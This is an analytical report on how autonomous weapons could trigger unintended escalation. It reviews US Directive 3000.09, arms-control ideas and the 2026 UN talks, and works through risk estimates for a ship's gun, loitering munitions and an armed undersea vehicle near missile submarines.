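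Human approval stops a weapon from choosing its own target, but an approval can cover more than the person intended. Under US policy, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm at a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the swarm is allowed to search for them one by one.

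If the tanks can drive at 30 km/h, after 20 minutes each could be anywhere within 10 km of its last known position, an area of about 314 square kilometres. Approval to attack those tanks has then become, in practice, approval to attack any tank in that area. Commanders could make the approval lapse when the formation breaks up. The swarm would then have to send new images and wait for a new decision, which it cannot do if the enemy is jamming the link.

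Human approval can also fail as a safeguard if only policy requires it. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole mission on their own, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said an operator still made the final decision to attack. A force under pressure could change that procedure quickly, but it would find it harder to remove a device that physically prevents the drone from firing without a signal.

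### Distance from nuclear forces

A state can reduce the risk of nuclear escalation by keeping armed autonomous weapons away from a rival's missile fields, submarine patrol areas, early-warning radars and nuclear command posts. If an exclusion zone extends 200 km from a missile field, a drone that enters it at 200 km/h takes an hour to reach the field. The rival can use that hour to ask about the drone, although a missile fired by the drone would arrive sooner.

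Submarines are harder to protect with off-limits areas because their safety depends on secrecy. If a navy declared half of a one-million-square-kilometre search area off limits, it would show its rival which half to search. The rival could instead limit its own weapons, for example by programming its undersea vehicles to attack only surface ships. That would protect missile submarines without revealing where they are, but it would also protect the attack submarines that threaten the rival's fleet.

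An exclusion zone around nuclear forces fails where they share bases or command networks with conventional forces, as RAND's Kaliningrad scenario illustrates. In that scenario, NATO could avoid the shared sites only by sparing some of the air defences and command posts it most wanted to destroy. An exclusion zone for armed vehicles also does not stop an unarmed vehicle from finding a submarine and reporting its position to forces that can sink it.

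### The Hague rule on drifting mines

The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine contact mines combines several of these limits. A state may lay unanchored mines only if they become harmless within an hour of leaving its control. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless once they miss. A state that stops watching its anchored mines must warn shipping about the danger zone as soon as military needs permit.

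The rule lets a mine stay dangerous for longer if it is anchored or if someone still controls it. The one-hour limit suits slow objects, since a mine drifting at 3 km/h can travel only 3 km before it becomes harmless. A drone flying at 200 km/h would cover that distance in 54 seconds, so a modern version of the rule should limit distance as well as time.

The convention does not obviously cover an armed vehicle that searches for ships by sound, but mines provide some evidence of how states react to weapons that trigger themselves. In April 1988 an Iranian mine nearly sank the American frigate *Samuel B. Roberts* in the Gulf. Nobody died, but four days later the United States attacked two Iranian oil platforms and sank or damaged several Iranian vessels. The United States held Iran responsible even though nobody had chosen that ship as a target. The two countries had clashed repeatedly before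 then, so the response might have been milder in a quieter period.

### US Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The original version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required a weapon to complete an attack within a time consistent with what its commanders and operators intended. If it could not, it had to stop or seek further human input. The policy set no equivalent limit on area.

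The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires the time frame, geographic area and other operational constraints on an engagement to be consistent with the commander's intentions. It was the first major update since 2012, according to Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original. Neither version sets a maximum number of hours or square kilometres, so a commander who intended a 30-day patrol across an ocean could satisfy the limits on both time and area.

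Under the 2012 policy, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle lost communications, it was allowed to attack only targets that an authorised person had already selected. This rule did not apply to autonomous weapons. Under the 2023 text, a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, unless it is exempt. A drone designed to search for new targets after losing its link would have an autonomous mode. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the 2023 text still lists jamming and degraded communications as possible causes of failure.

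In 2012 the Pentagon exempted supervised autonomous weapons from a special senior review if they defended crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and did not select people as targets. The 2023 version extends the exemption to supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and limits it to weapons that target objects. An uncrewed ship can therefore carry an automatic defence into disputed waters without the senior review, though ordinary approval procedures still apply. This matters for escalation because, if a glitch made the defence fire at a passing aircraft, nobody would be on board to switch it off.

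The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons let the deputy defence secretary waive most of the senior review for an urgent military need. Such a waiver is understandable in a war, but a government is most likely to see its needs as urgent during a crisis, when a mistaken attack is also most dangerous.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the review is. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. War on the Rocks points out that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, so the protection depends on what the reviewing officials decide. Neither version of the directive mentions escalation in its policy section. Both direct designers to consider the consequences of an unintended engagement, which could include a war, without requiring them to estimate that risk.

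The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The Pentagon appears not to have published a new version by the start of December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", but does not specify how quickly the correction must take effect.

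Other US documents from 2026 suggest policy could move in different directions. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that revised targeting doctrine, approved in April, says the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be accurate because the doctrine describes a possible future need.

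*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft law that a Senate committee approved in June. The law would require ways to intervene in or terminate an attack, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how weapons select targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect data on failures and near misses, which could supply some of the missing evidence about how often weapons go wrong. The draft prohibits using autonomy or AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, but that ban would not stop a conventional autonomous weapon from sinking a rival's missile submarine. It was uncertain whether Congress would pass the draft, and the Pentagon had proposed cutting its testing office's budget by two-thirds.

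### Agreements between rivals

A country's restraint does less to prevent escalation if an adversary misreads what the country's weapons are doing. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when their ships and aircraft regularly harassed each other. Their 1972 agreement on incidents at sea required ships to keep a safe distance when following the other side's vessels, and barred crews from simulating attacks by pointing weapons at those vessels. Each side had to give several days' notice of activities that endangered ships or aircraft. The navies also met every year to discuss incidents.

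The agreement set no fixed distance and left much to captains' judgement, but software needs a more exact rule. Two navies might agree, for example, that their armed drones will stay 15 km apart. If two drones broke the rule and flew towards each other at 200 km/h each, they would take almost two minutes to close from 15 km to 2 km. Their operators could use that time to turn them around before they were so close that a false alarm would leave people only seconds to react.

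A rule of this kind can work at machine speed because the governments negotiate it in advance and the drones apply it themselves. But a navy could abuse it. If one navy's drones always retreat to keep the distance, the other can drive them out of a strait by flying towards them. The agreement would therefore need a rule on which side gives way, like the rules ships already follow to avoid collisions.

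A state could notify others where and when its autonomous weapons will operate and how they will respond if approached. Other forces could then avoid the area or at least know what to expect. An enemy could also use the notice to find the weapons. The state could reduce that risk by announcing a much larger area than it planned to use, but a notice covering half an ocean for a year would be nearly useless to other forces.

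Marking a drone with lights, painted symbols or a radio signal would help a government identify who owns it and whether anyone is aboard. Quick identification helped the Baltic governments respond calmly to stray Ukrainian drones. But if rivals are more willing to shoot at something without a crew, a drone marked as uncrewed may attract more fire. Militaries would probably remove the markings or turn off the signals once a war began, so marking is mainly a peacetime measure.

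Hotlines are too slow to stop the start of a fast clash. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slow their messages were. Even with a perfect connection, leaders need minutes to find out what has happened and decide what to say, while the growing exchange in the earlier model produced 387 attacks in one minute. A hotline can still influence whether governments send more forces afterwards, and it would be more useful if officials on each end had reliable records from their own weapons.

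An agreed pause would have to start automatically, like the five-second halt in futures trading in 2010. Each side might program its weapons to stop attacking for 30 seconds after more than five shots in a designated area. Missiles already in flight would keep going. If only one of two opposing swarms stopped, the other could fire all its missiles before the first resumed.

The pause would be safer if it stopped attacks on ships, aircraft and launchers but let defences keep shooting down incoming missiles. A side that obeyed would then be less exposed to one that cheated. This exception would work better for warships with good defences than for small drones that can protect themselves only by firing first. Each force would also need its own way to detect the event that triggers the pause, because jamming would block a radio message and an enemy might forge one before attacking.

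### Verifying software settings

An inspector can count missiles and check that a radio is present, but a crew can change a software setting, such as the Patriot's firing mode, after the inspector leaves. A government that showed its software to a rival might also help the rival defeat the weapon.

Physical limits are easier to verify than software limits. A drone with no room for a second missile cannot exceed a one-missile cap, and one with a short-range battery cannot cross an ocean. However, physical limits permanently reduce the drone's military value. Its owner can remove a software limit during a war, which makes that kind of limit more attractive to the owner but worries the rival.

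Random inspections could deter cheating if changing a setting took a long time. Suppose 10% of a force of 500 drones had a forbidden setting. Inspectors who checked 28 drones at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if crews could change the setting on every drone in the hour before the inspectors arrived, the same inspection would not reveal the violation.

Governments could instead check what a weapon did after an incident, using records like the "glass boxes" that Altmann and Sauer propose. To show that it had not rewritten a record, a state could follow these steps:

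1. When the weapon makes the record, a computer calculates a short code from it. Changing the record would change the code.
2. The state immediately gives its rival the code, which does not reveal what the record contains.
3. If the two sides later dispute an incident, the state shows the relevant record to an agreed inspector.
4. The inspector recalculates the code and compares it with the one the rival received.

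A match between the record and the code would show that the record had not changed since the state handed over the code, but not that the recorder had worked correctly or that its owner had not fed it false data. The state might also refuse to open the record, or the weapon might have been out of contact and unable to send the code. Records can therefore help a government that wants to show that an attack was an accident, but they offer little protection against a government determined to cheat.

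A government can limit its own weapons even if it cannot verify a rival's settings. Agreements help most when both sides want to avoid a clash and mainly fear misunderstanding each other.

### The UN talks

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023 the treaty's group of government experts agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon may attack and the duration, area and scale of its operation. These limits are largely the ones that reduce damage potential, but the agreement is not legally binding.

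In September 2026 the group of experts agreed by consensus on "elements for an instrument" without deciding what legal status an instrument would have, according to Anews. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) argued that states could use these elements as the basis for a one-year negotiation on a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

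The following month, the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations. Anews quotes the Red Cross as saying that 163 states supported it. The vote shows widespread demand, but General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states. The committee can approve them by majority, whereas the weapons convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a proposal.

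That difference shaped the convention's review conference in Geneva in November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will keep developing an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be legally binding.

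| Participant | Position in November 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| United States | Opposed a commitment to binding rules |
| Russia | Opposed a commitment to binding rules and raised procedural objections |
| Treaty supporters | Wanted negotiations on a binding treaty to begin |
| Red Cross | Wanted a binding treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest |

The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) also lists Israel among the opponents, and reports that several formal meetings were cancelled because of Russia's objections. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that supported a treaty during the conference. Opponents of new obligations can argue that the existing laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons. Those laws prohibit deliberate attacks on civilians, but they do not specify how long an armed drone may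 patrol near a rival's fleet before a war.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the outcome. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the development and use of the rest.

These proposals would reduce some escalation risks, because a weapon that operates briefly in a small area is less likely to encounter neutral ships or civilians. But their main purpose is to protect people under the laws of war. The new mandate centres on how those laws apply to autonomous weapons, though it also allows for other measures. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, attributes the growing calls for regulation or a ban to ethical concerns.

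A treaty that does not directly address escalation could miss some of the most dangerous deployments. A ban on weapons that target people might not cover an undersea vehicle that attacks warships, even one with 200 people aboard. A rule that kept autonomous weapons away from civilians could still allow them to hunt submarines in an empty ocean. A ban on unpredictable weapons would help more, but two weapons that each behave predictably in tests can still trigger attacks from each other when they meet. To address escalation directly, the treaty would also need rules on distance from nuclear forces, automatic return fire and armed patrols before a war.

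Treaty supporters could also negotiate outside the weapons convention, so that Russia and the United States could not block the text. Other states did this with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, which neither country has joined. Such a treaty could protect civilians in many conflicts and put some political pressure on the states that stayed out. But if Russia and the United States stayed out, it would not legally limit their forces in a crisis between them, where escalation could do the most harm.

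## Three deployments assessed from start to finish

Whatever rules governments agree on, someone still has to judge whether a particular weapon should go on a particular mission. This section assesses a gun defending a warship, a batch of loitering munitions over a front where signals are jammed, and an armed undersea vehicle near a rival's missile submarines. Manufacturers and other sources publish some of the figures for the gun and the munitions. The other figures are assumptions, which an assessor would replace with measured values.

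### A supervised gun on a warship

The Phalanx gun fires 3,000 or 4,500 rounds a minute and holds 1,550 rounds, according to General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems' *PHALANX Close In Weapon System* (2024). At the higher rate it can fire for about 21 seconds before it needs reloading, which Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* calls enough for several engagements. If each attack takes a four-second burst and the gun can start a new attack every ten seconds, it can make five attacks before reloading.

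The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *MK-15 Phalanx CIWS* gives an effective range of 1,625 yards, or about 1.5 km, so the gun covers about 7 square kilometres around the ship. At its maximum range of 6,000 yards, the gun would cover about 95 square kilometres. An airliner cruising at 10 km is beyond both ranges, which rules out a repeat of the *Vincennes* disaster unless the airliner is flying low.

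A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers the last 1.5 km in five seconds. Nobody can approve a shot that quickly, so the crew sets the gun to automatic, and a supervisor can only prevent further bursts. If four friendly aircraft fly past at 20-second intervals and faulty software mistakes them all for missiles, the gun will attack two of them if the supervisor needs 30 seconds to realise that it has fired at a friendly aircraft and to switch it off.

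| Change | Friendly aircraft attacked |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2 |
| The supervisor stops the gun within 10 seconds | 1 |
| Nobody stops the gun for five minutes | 4 |
| 3,000 rounds a minute instead of 4,500 | 2 |
| One attack a minute at most | 1 |
| No automatic fire into the sector the aircraft use | 0 |

A five-minute delay is plausible. When the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two friendly jets in 2024, the officer on watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report, according to Air Force Times. The cruiser had fired two missiles, each after a human decision, and then stopped. A gun in automatic mode could have kept firing without another human decision.

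Firing fewer rounds per minute would not reduce the risk, because the gun would still attack as many aircraft, with fewer bullets for each. Limiting the gun to one attack a minute would reduce it, but would leave the ship defenceless against a second missile arriving seconds after the first. A better radio link would make no difference, because the operators are on board and, as Scharre points out, control such weapons by cable.

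The no-fire sector helps most because no other change saves the first aircraft. C-RAM, an American system that defends bases against rockets and mortar shells, automatically creates such a sector around each friendly aircraft, and a person also checks every target. But a sector that moves with an aircraft works only if the system knows the aircraft is friendly, and the *Gettysburg*'s crew had the two jets labelled "unknown". A fixed corridor would avoid this problem, but an enemy who learned its location could send missiles along it.

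The worst plausible target is a rival's crewed aircraft making a close pass during a crisis. The nearest precedent involved allies. In June 1996 a Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* shot down an American A-6E attack aircraft towing a practice target, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. Both crew members ejected, and a boat from the destroyer rescued them. A US Navy spokesman said, "This is not something to get mad about," and President Clinton accepted Japan's apology.

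A rival that lost a crew would probably react more like the teams in Lin-Greenberg's wargames, which all recommended strikes when people had died. The ship's officers could at least explain quickly what had happened, although early explanations can be wrong. Officials first blamed the *Yugiri* shooting on a mechanical failure and later found that human error had caused it.

The rival's pilot might also fire first. The day after a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, an American F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft, though nobody died. A pilot facing a rival's warship would have even more reason to treat the gun's tracking radar as the start of an attack.

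### Loitering munitions over a jammed front

*MINI HARPY* (2025), a brochure from the Israeli manufacturer IAI, lists a speed of 200 knots (370 km/h), a range of 100 km, an endurance of one hour and a 7 kg warhead. The munition can find and attack fixed or moving targets either automatically or with a human in the loop. In this scenario, jamming has cut the communications link and commanders launch 12 of these munitions in automatic mode.

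A munition flying at 370 km/h for an hour would travel almost four times its listed range, so it probably searches more slowly. We assume that it searches for 50 minutes at 120 km/h and scans a strip 500 metres wide, which covers 50 square kilometres. We also assume that the software would wrongly accept one object per 50 square kilometres as a target, a rate within the range Jacques used, and that the enemy has moved all the real targets away.

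Each munition then has a 63% chance of making a wrong attack, and the 12 together would make 7.6 wrong attacks on average. Nobody can recall them, so the intervention time is the full 50 minutes of searching. Their listed range lets them reach about 31,400 square kilometres, but they search only 600.

| Change | Wrong attacks on average |
| --- | --- |
| None | 7.6 |
| Search for 25 minutes instead of 50 | 4.7 |
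| Launch four, then check the results before launching more | 2.5 |
| Operators can call off all 12 after 10 minutes | 2.2 |
| All 12 search the same 60 square kilometres | 1.2 |

The last figure is the number of objects attacked, since several munitions could hit the same one. Reducing the search area helps most, and it works without a radio link. But it also makes the batch much less useful militarily, because the munitions now search a tenth of the ground. And if false navigation signals shift the munitions by 20 km, they will search an area that nobody has checked for civilians.

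Scharre gives the larger Harpy's endurance as more than two and a half hours, while Palladyne AI's marketing page, *HARPY*, gives up to nine. Under the same assumptions, 12 munitions would make 11.4 wrong attacks in two and a half hours of searching and 12 in nine hours, because each can attack only once. The difference matters much more for a ceasefire, which the munitions could break up to nine hours after it began.

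IAI's Harop also flies for nine hours, but according to IAI's *HAROP* (2025), remote operators supervise it and can abort its attack. They could therefore stop it when a ceasefire began if their link to the weapon still worked.

Scharre recounts an incident from the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo that shows the value of a communications link. An American crew was steering a weapon by video towards the reported position of a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. He could react so quickly partly because he was already watching and had his hands on the controls. Scharre suggests that operators in nearby vehicles could approve attacks over short, jam-resistant links, which would provide some of this protection at a front where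 communications are jammed.

If the front is near a border, the worst plausible target is a radar crew in a neighbouring country that is not at war. The stray drones in the Baltic region, though not autonomous weapons, show how little time a neighbour may have. Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Latvian radar detected a drone only about ten minutes before it exploded. Global News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace* (2026) reports that in May a NATO jet shot down another about 14 minutes after it entered Estonia. Neighbours respond to strays by putting their air defences on alert. If the stray were a munition that homes in on radars, switching on more radars to find it would give it more targets.

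After the March incidents, no Baltic government signalled that it would invoke Article 4 (consultation) or Article 5 (collective defence) of the NATO treaty. Estonia's military commander said his forces would not fire at a drone if there was any risk of their shots landing in Russia. A government whose radar crew had died would probably demand an inquiry and compensation if the weapon's owner was friendly, but might bomb the launch site if the owner was hostile.

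The owner's enemy might also exploit the mistake. Russia's foreign intelligence service claimed that Ukraine was using Latvian territory to attack Russia, and said it knew the locations of "decision-making centers" in Latvia, according to The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026). An assessor should therefore consider how both the state that suffers the attack and the owner's enemy might respond.

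### An undersea vehicle near missile submarines

All the inputs in this case are assumptions. Two nuclear powers are fighting a limited conventional war. One sends an armed undersea vehicle on a 30-day patrol of 100,000 square kilometres of ocean, with permission to attack the other's attack submarines. The vehicle moves at 5 km/h, carries four torpedoes, detects submarines up to 5 km away and contacts its operators every three days. One of the rival's missile submarines is also in the area, moving at 10 km/h. In one encounter out of five, the vehicle's software would mistake it for an attack submarine.

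An order takes up to three days to reach the vehicle. The vehicle can travel 360 km in that time, so it could be anywhere within an area of about 407,000 square kilometres, nearly 60,000 times the area the ship's gun covers.

The vehicle's low speed does little to prevent an encounter, because the submarine is moving too. If both move in random directions, their average speed relative to each other is about 10.6 km/h. The average number of encounters over the 720 hours of the patrol is then:

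**10 km × 10.6 km/h × 720 hours ÷ 100,000 km² = 0.76**

If the vehicle made an error in one encounter out of five, it would make 0.15 wrong attacks on average and have a 14% chance of attacking the missile submarine at least once. The real chance could be lower, because a submarine crew that heard the vehicle would steer away from it.

| Change | Chance of attacking the missile submarine |
| --- | --- |
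| None | 14% |
| Contact every day instead of every three days | 14% |
| One torpedo instead of four | 14% |
| Half the speed | 14% |
| Half the patrol area, with the submarine still inside | 26% |
| A 10-day patrol | 5% |
| A patrol area where the submarine spends a tenth as much time | 1.5% |
| Attacks only in self-defence | 0.8% |

More frequent contact does not prevent the first attack, because the vehicle fires without human approval. If it had to wait for approval until its next scheduled contact, the average wait would be 36 hours, and the submarine could be 360 km away by then. A smaller patrol area, which helped most with the loitering munitions, increases the risk here if it concentrates the search where the submarine is.

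Allowing attacks only in self-defence helps most, if we also assume that the software wrongly concludes it is under attack in one encounter out of 100. Scharre calls a vehicle with this rule "fail-dangerous", and one that may attack new targets after losing contact "fail-deadly". He thinks limited self-defence could be valuable, but finds it less clear that militaries need offensive weapons that choose their own targets. The self-defence rule would defeat the purpose of a patrol meant to hunt attack submarines, so a navy with that aim may prefer to move the vehicle elsewhere.

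The rival's reaction is uncertain and would depend largely on what it believed. If it knew that one of the other side's vehicles had attacked by mistake, it might respond with conventional attacks on that side's ships. But the other side might be unable to explain the attack for three days, and by then the rival might fear that the other side had learned to find its submarines.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if preventive strikes on nuclear weapons become more feasible, all nuclear powers will have to assume that they are more likely to lose their own weapons. A government that drew this conclusion from the loss of one submarine might put its remaining nuclear forces on alert or give commanders advance authority to launch. It would feel the most pressure to do so if it had no other missile submarine at sea.

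Governments can suspect an attack even when nobody has made one. After the Russian submarine *Kursk* sank in August 2000, Russian officials suggested that it had collided with a foreign submarine. Investigators later blamed the explosion of a torpedo aboard the *Kursk*. Russia did not retaliate, but it was not at war with the countries it suspected.

### Why the slowest weapon may carry the gravest risk

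| | Ship's gun | Loitering munitions | Undersea vehicle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intervention time | 30 seconds | 50 minutes | Up to 3 days |
| Wrong attacks on average | 2, if the software is faulty | 7.6 | 0.15 |
| Worst plausible target | A rival's crewed aircraft | A neighbour's radar crew | A missile submarine |

The munitions would make about 50 wrong attacks for every one the undersea vehicle made. The vehicle is still more likely to cause a nuclear crisis if sinking a missile submarine is more than 50 times as likely to cause one as a wrong attack at the front. That is plausible, because most wrong attacks at the front would hit trucks or buildings in a country already at war.

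The danger comes from two effects of low speed. A slow vehicle uses little energy and makes little noise, so it can stay for weeks in waters where a faster one would run out of power or be detected. It also takes a long time to withdraw. If governments agree to keep such weapons at least 200 km from a submarine base, a vehicle beside the base needs 40 hours to leave the area after it receives the order.

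Where the weapon operates can reverse this ranking. In waters that missile submarines never enter, the same vehicle and software might threaten only a few attack submarines, and the munitions over the front would then be the greater concern.

### Common errors in an assessment

A supervisor is a safeguard only if that person has enough time to intervene. The gun's first burst lasts four seconds and its supervisor needs 30 to intervene, so the supervisor can protect later aircraft but not the first. An assessor should be suspicious of a document that describes a weapon as "human on the loop" but gives no intervention time. A supervisor who takes over can also make things worse. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 disengaged because ice had blocked the airspeed sensors. The aircraft was flying normally, but the pilots misread its behaviour and stalled it, and all 228 people on board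 died.

Averaging scores can hide a decisive weakness. Suppose an assessor rates speed, mobility and communications from 1 (little danger) to 5 (great danger). The munitions might score 3, 3 and 5, and the undersea vehicle 1, 5 and 5, so both average 3.7. If the vehicle then makes contact every day, its communications score might fall to 3 and its average to 3.0. It now looks safer than the munitions, but it still has a 14% chance of attacking the missile submarine. A single overall score is the usual sign of this error. The assessor should instead treat some answers as disqualifying, so that a vehicle likely to meet missile submarines fails whatever its other scores.

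Treating identical weapons as independent makes mass failures look almost impossible. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a software flaw makes a munition attack ambulances. If each of the 12 munitions had a separate 5% chance of having the flaw, the chance that six or more had it would be about 1 in 90,000. If they all run the same software, the chance that all 12 have the flaw is 1 in 20. The average number of flawed munitions is 0.6 in both cases, so an assessment that reports only averages won't show the difference.

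Outside events can also disable many machines at once. In 2011 a tsunami knocked out 12 of the 13 backup generators at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Jamming can affect every drone within range. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports that at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace on the night of 10–11 November 2026. Assessors should look for calculations that multiply the failure rates of identical weapons, and for backups that use the same software or navigation signals.

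Peacetime tests can mislead, partly because they rarely include an enemy trying to deceive the weapon. Scharre describes a study in which image-recognition software identified static and wavy lines as animals or other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. A munition's developers could test it on thousands of ordinary vehicles without discovering this kind of weakness.

Some conditions cannot be reproduced in tests. The navy deploying the undersea vehicle cannot try it against a rival's missile submarine, so it can only estimate how often the software would mistake one for an attack submarine. If the software made this mistake in one encounter in two instead of one in five, the chance of an attack would rise from 14% to 32%. A test report that gives a success rate without describing the jamming, decoys and targets used is a warning sign.

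Even so, militaries should not dismiss peacetime failures. The *Yugiri* shot down the wrong aircraft during an exercise in clear weather. Patriot crews had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training before the 2003 shootings. An assessor should expect a weapon that fails under easy conditions to do worse in war, and should ask what the military changed after each failure.
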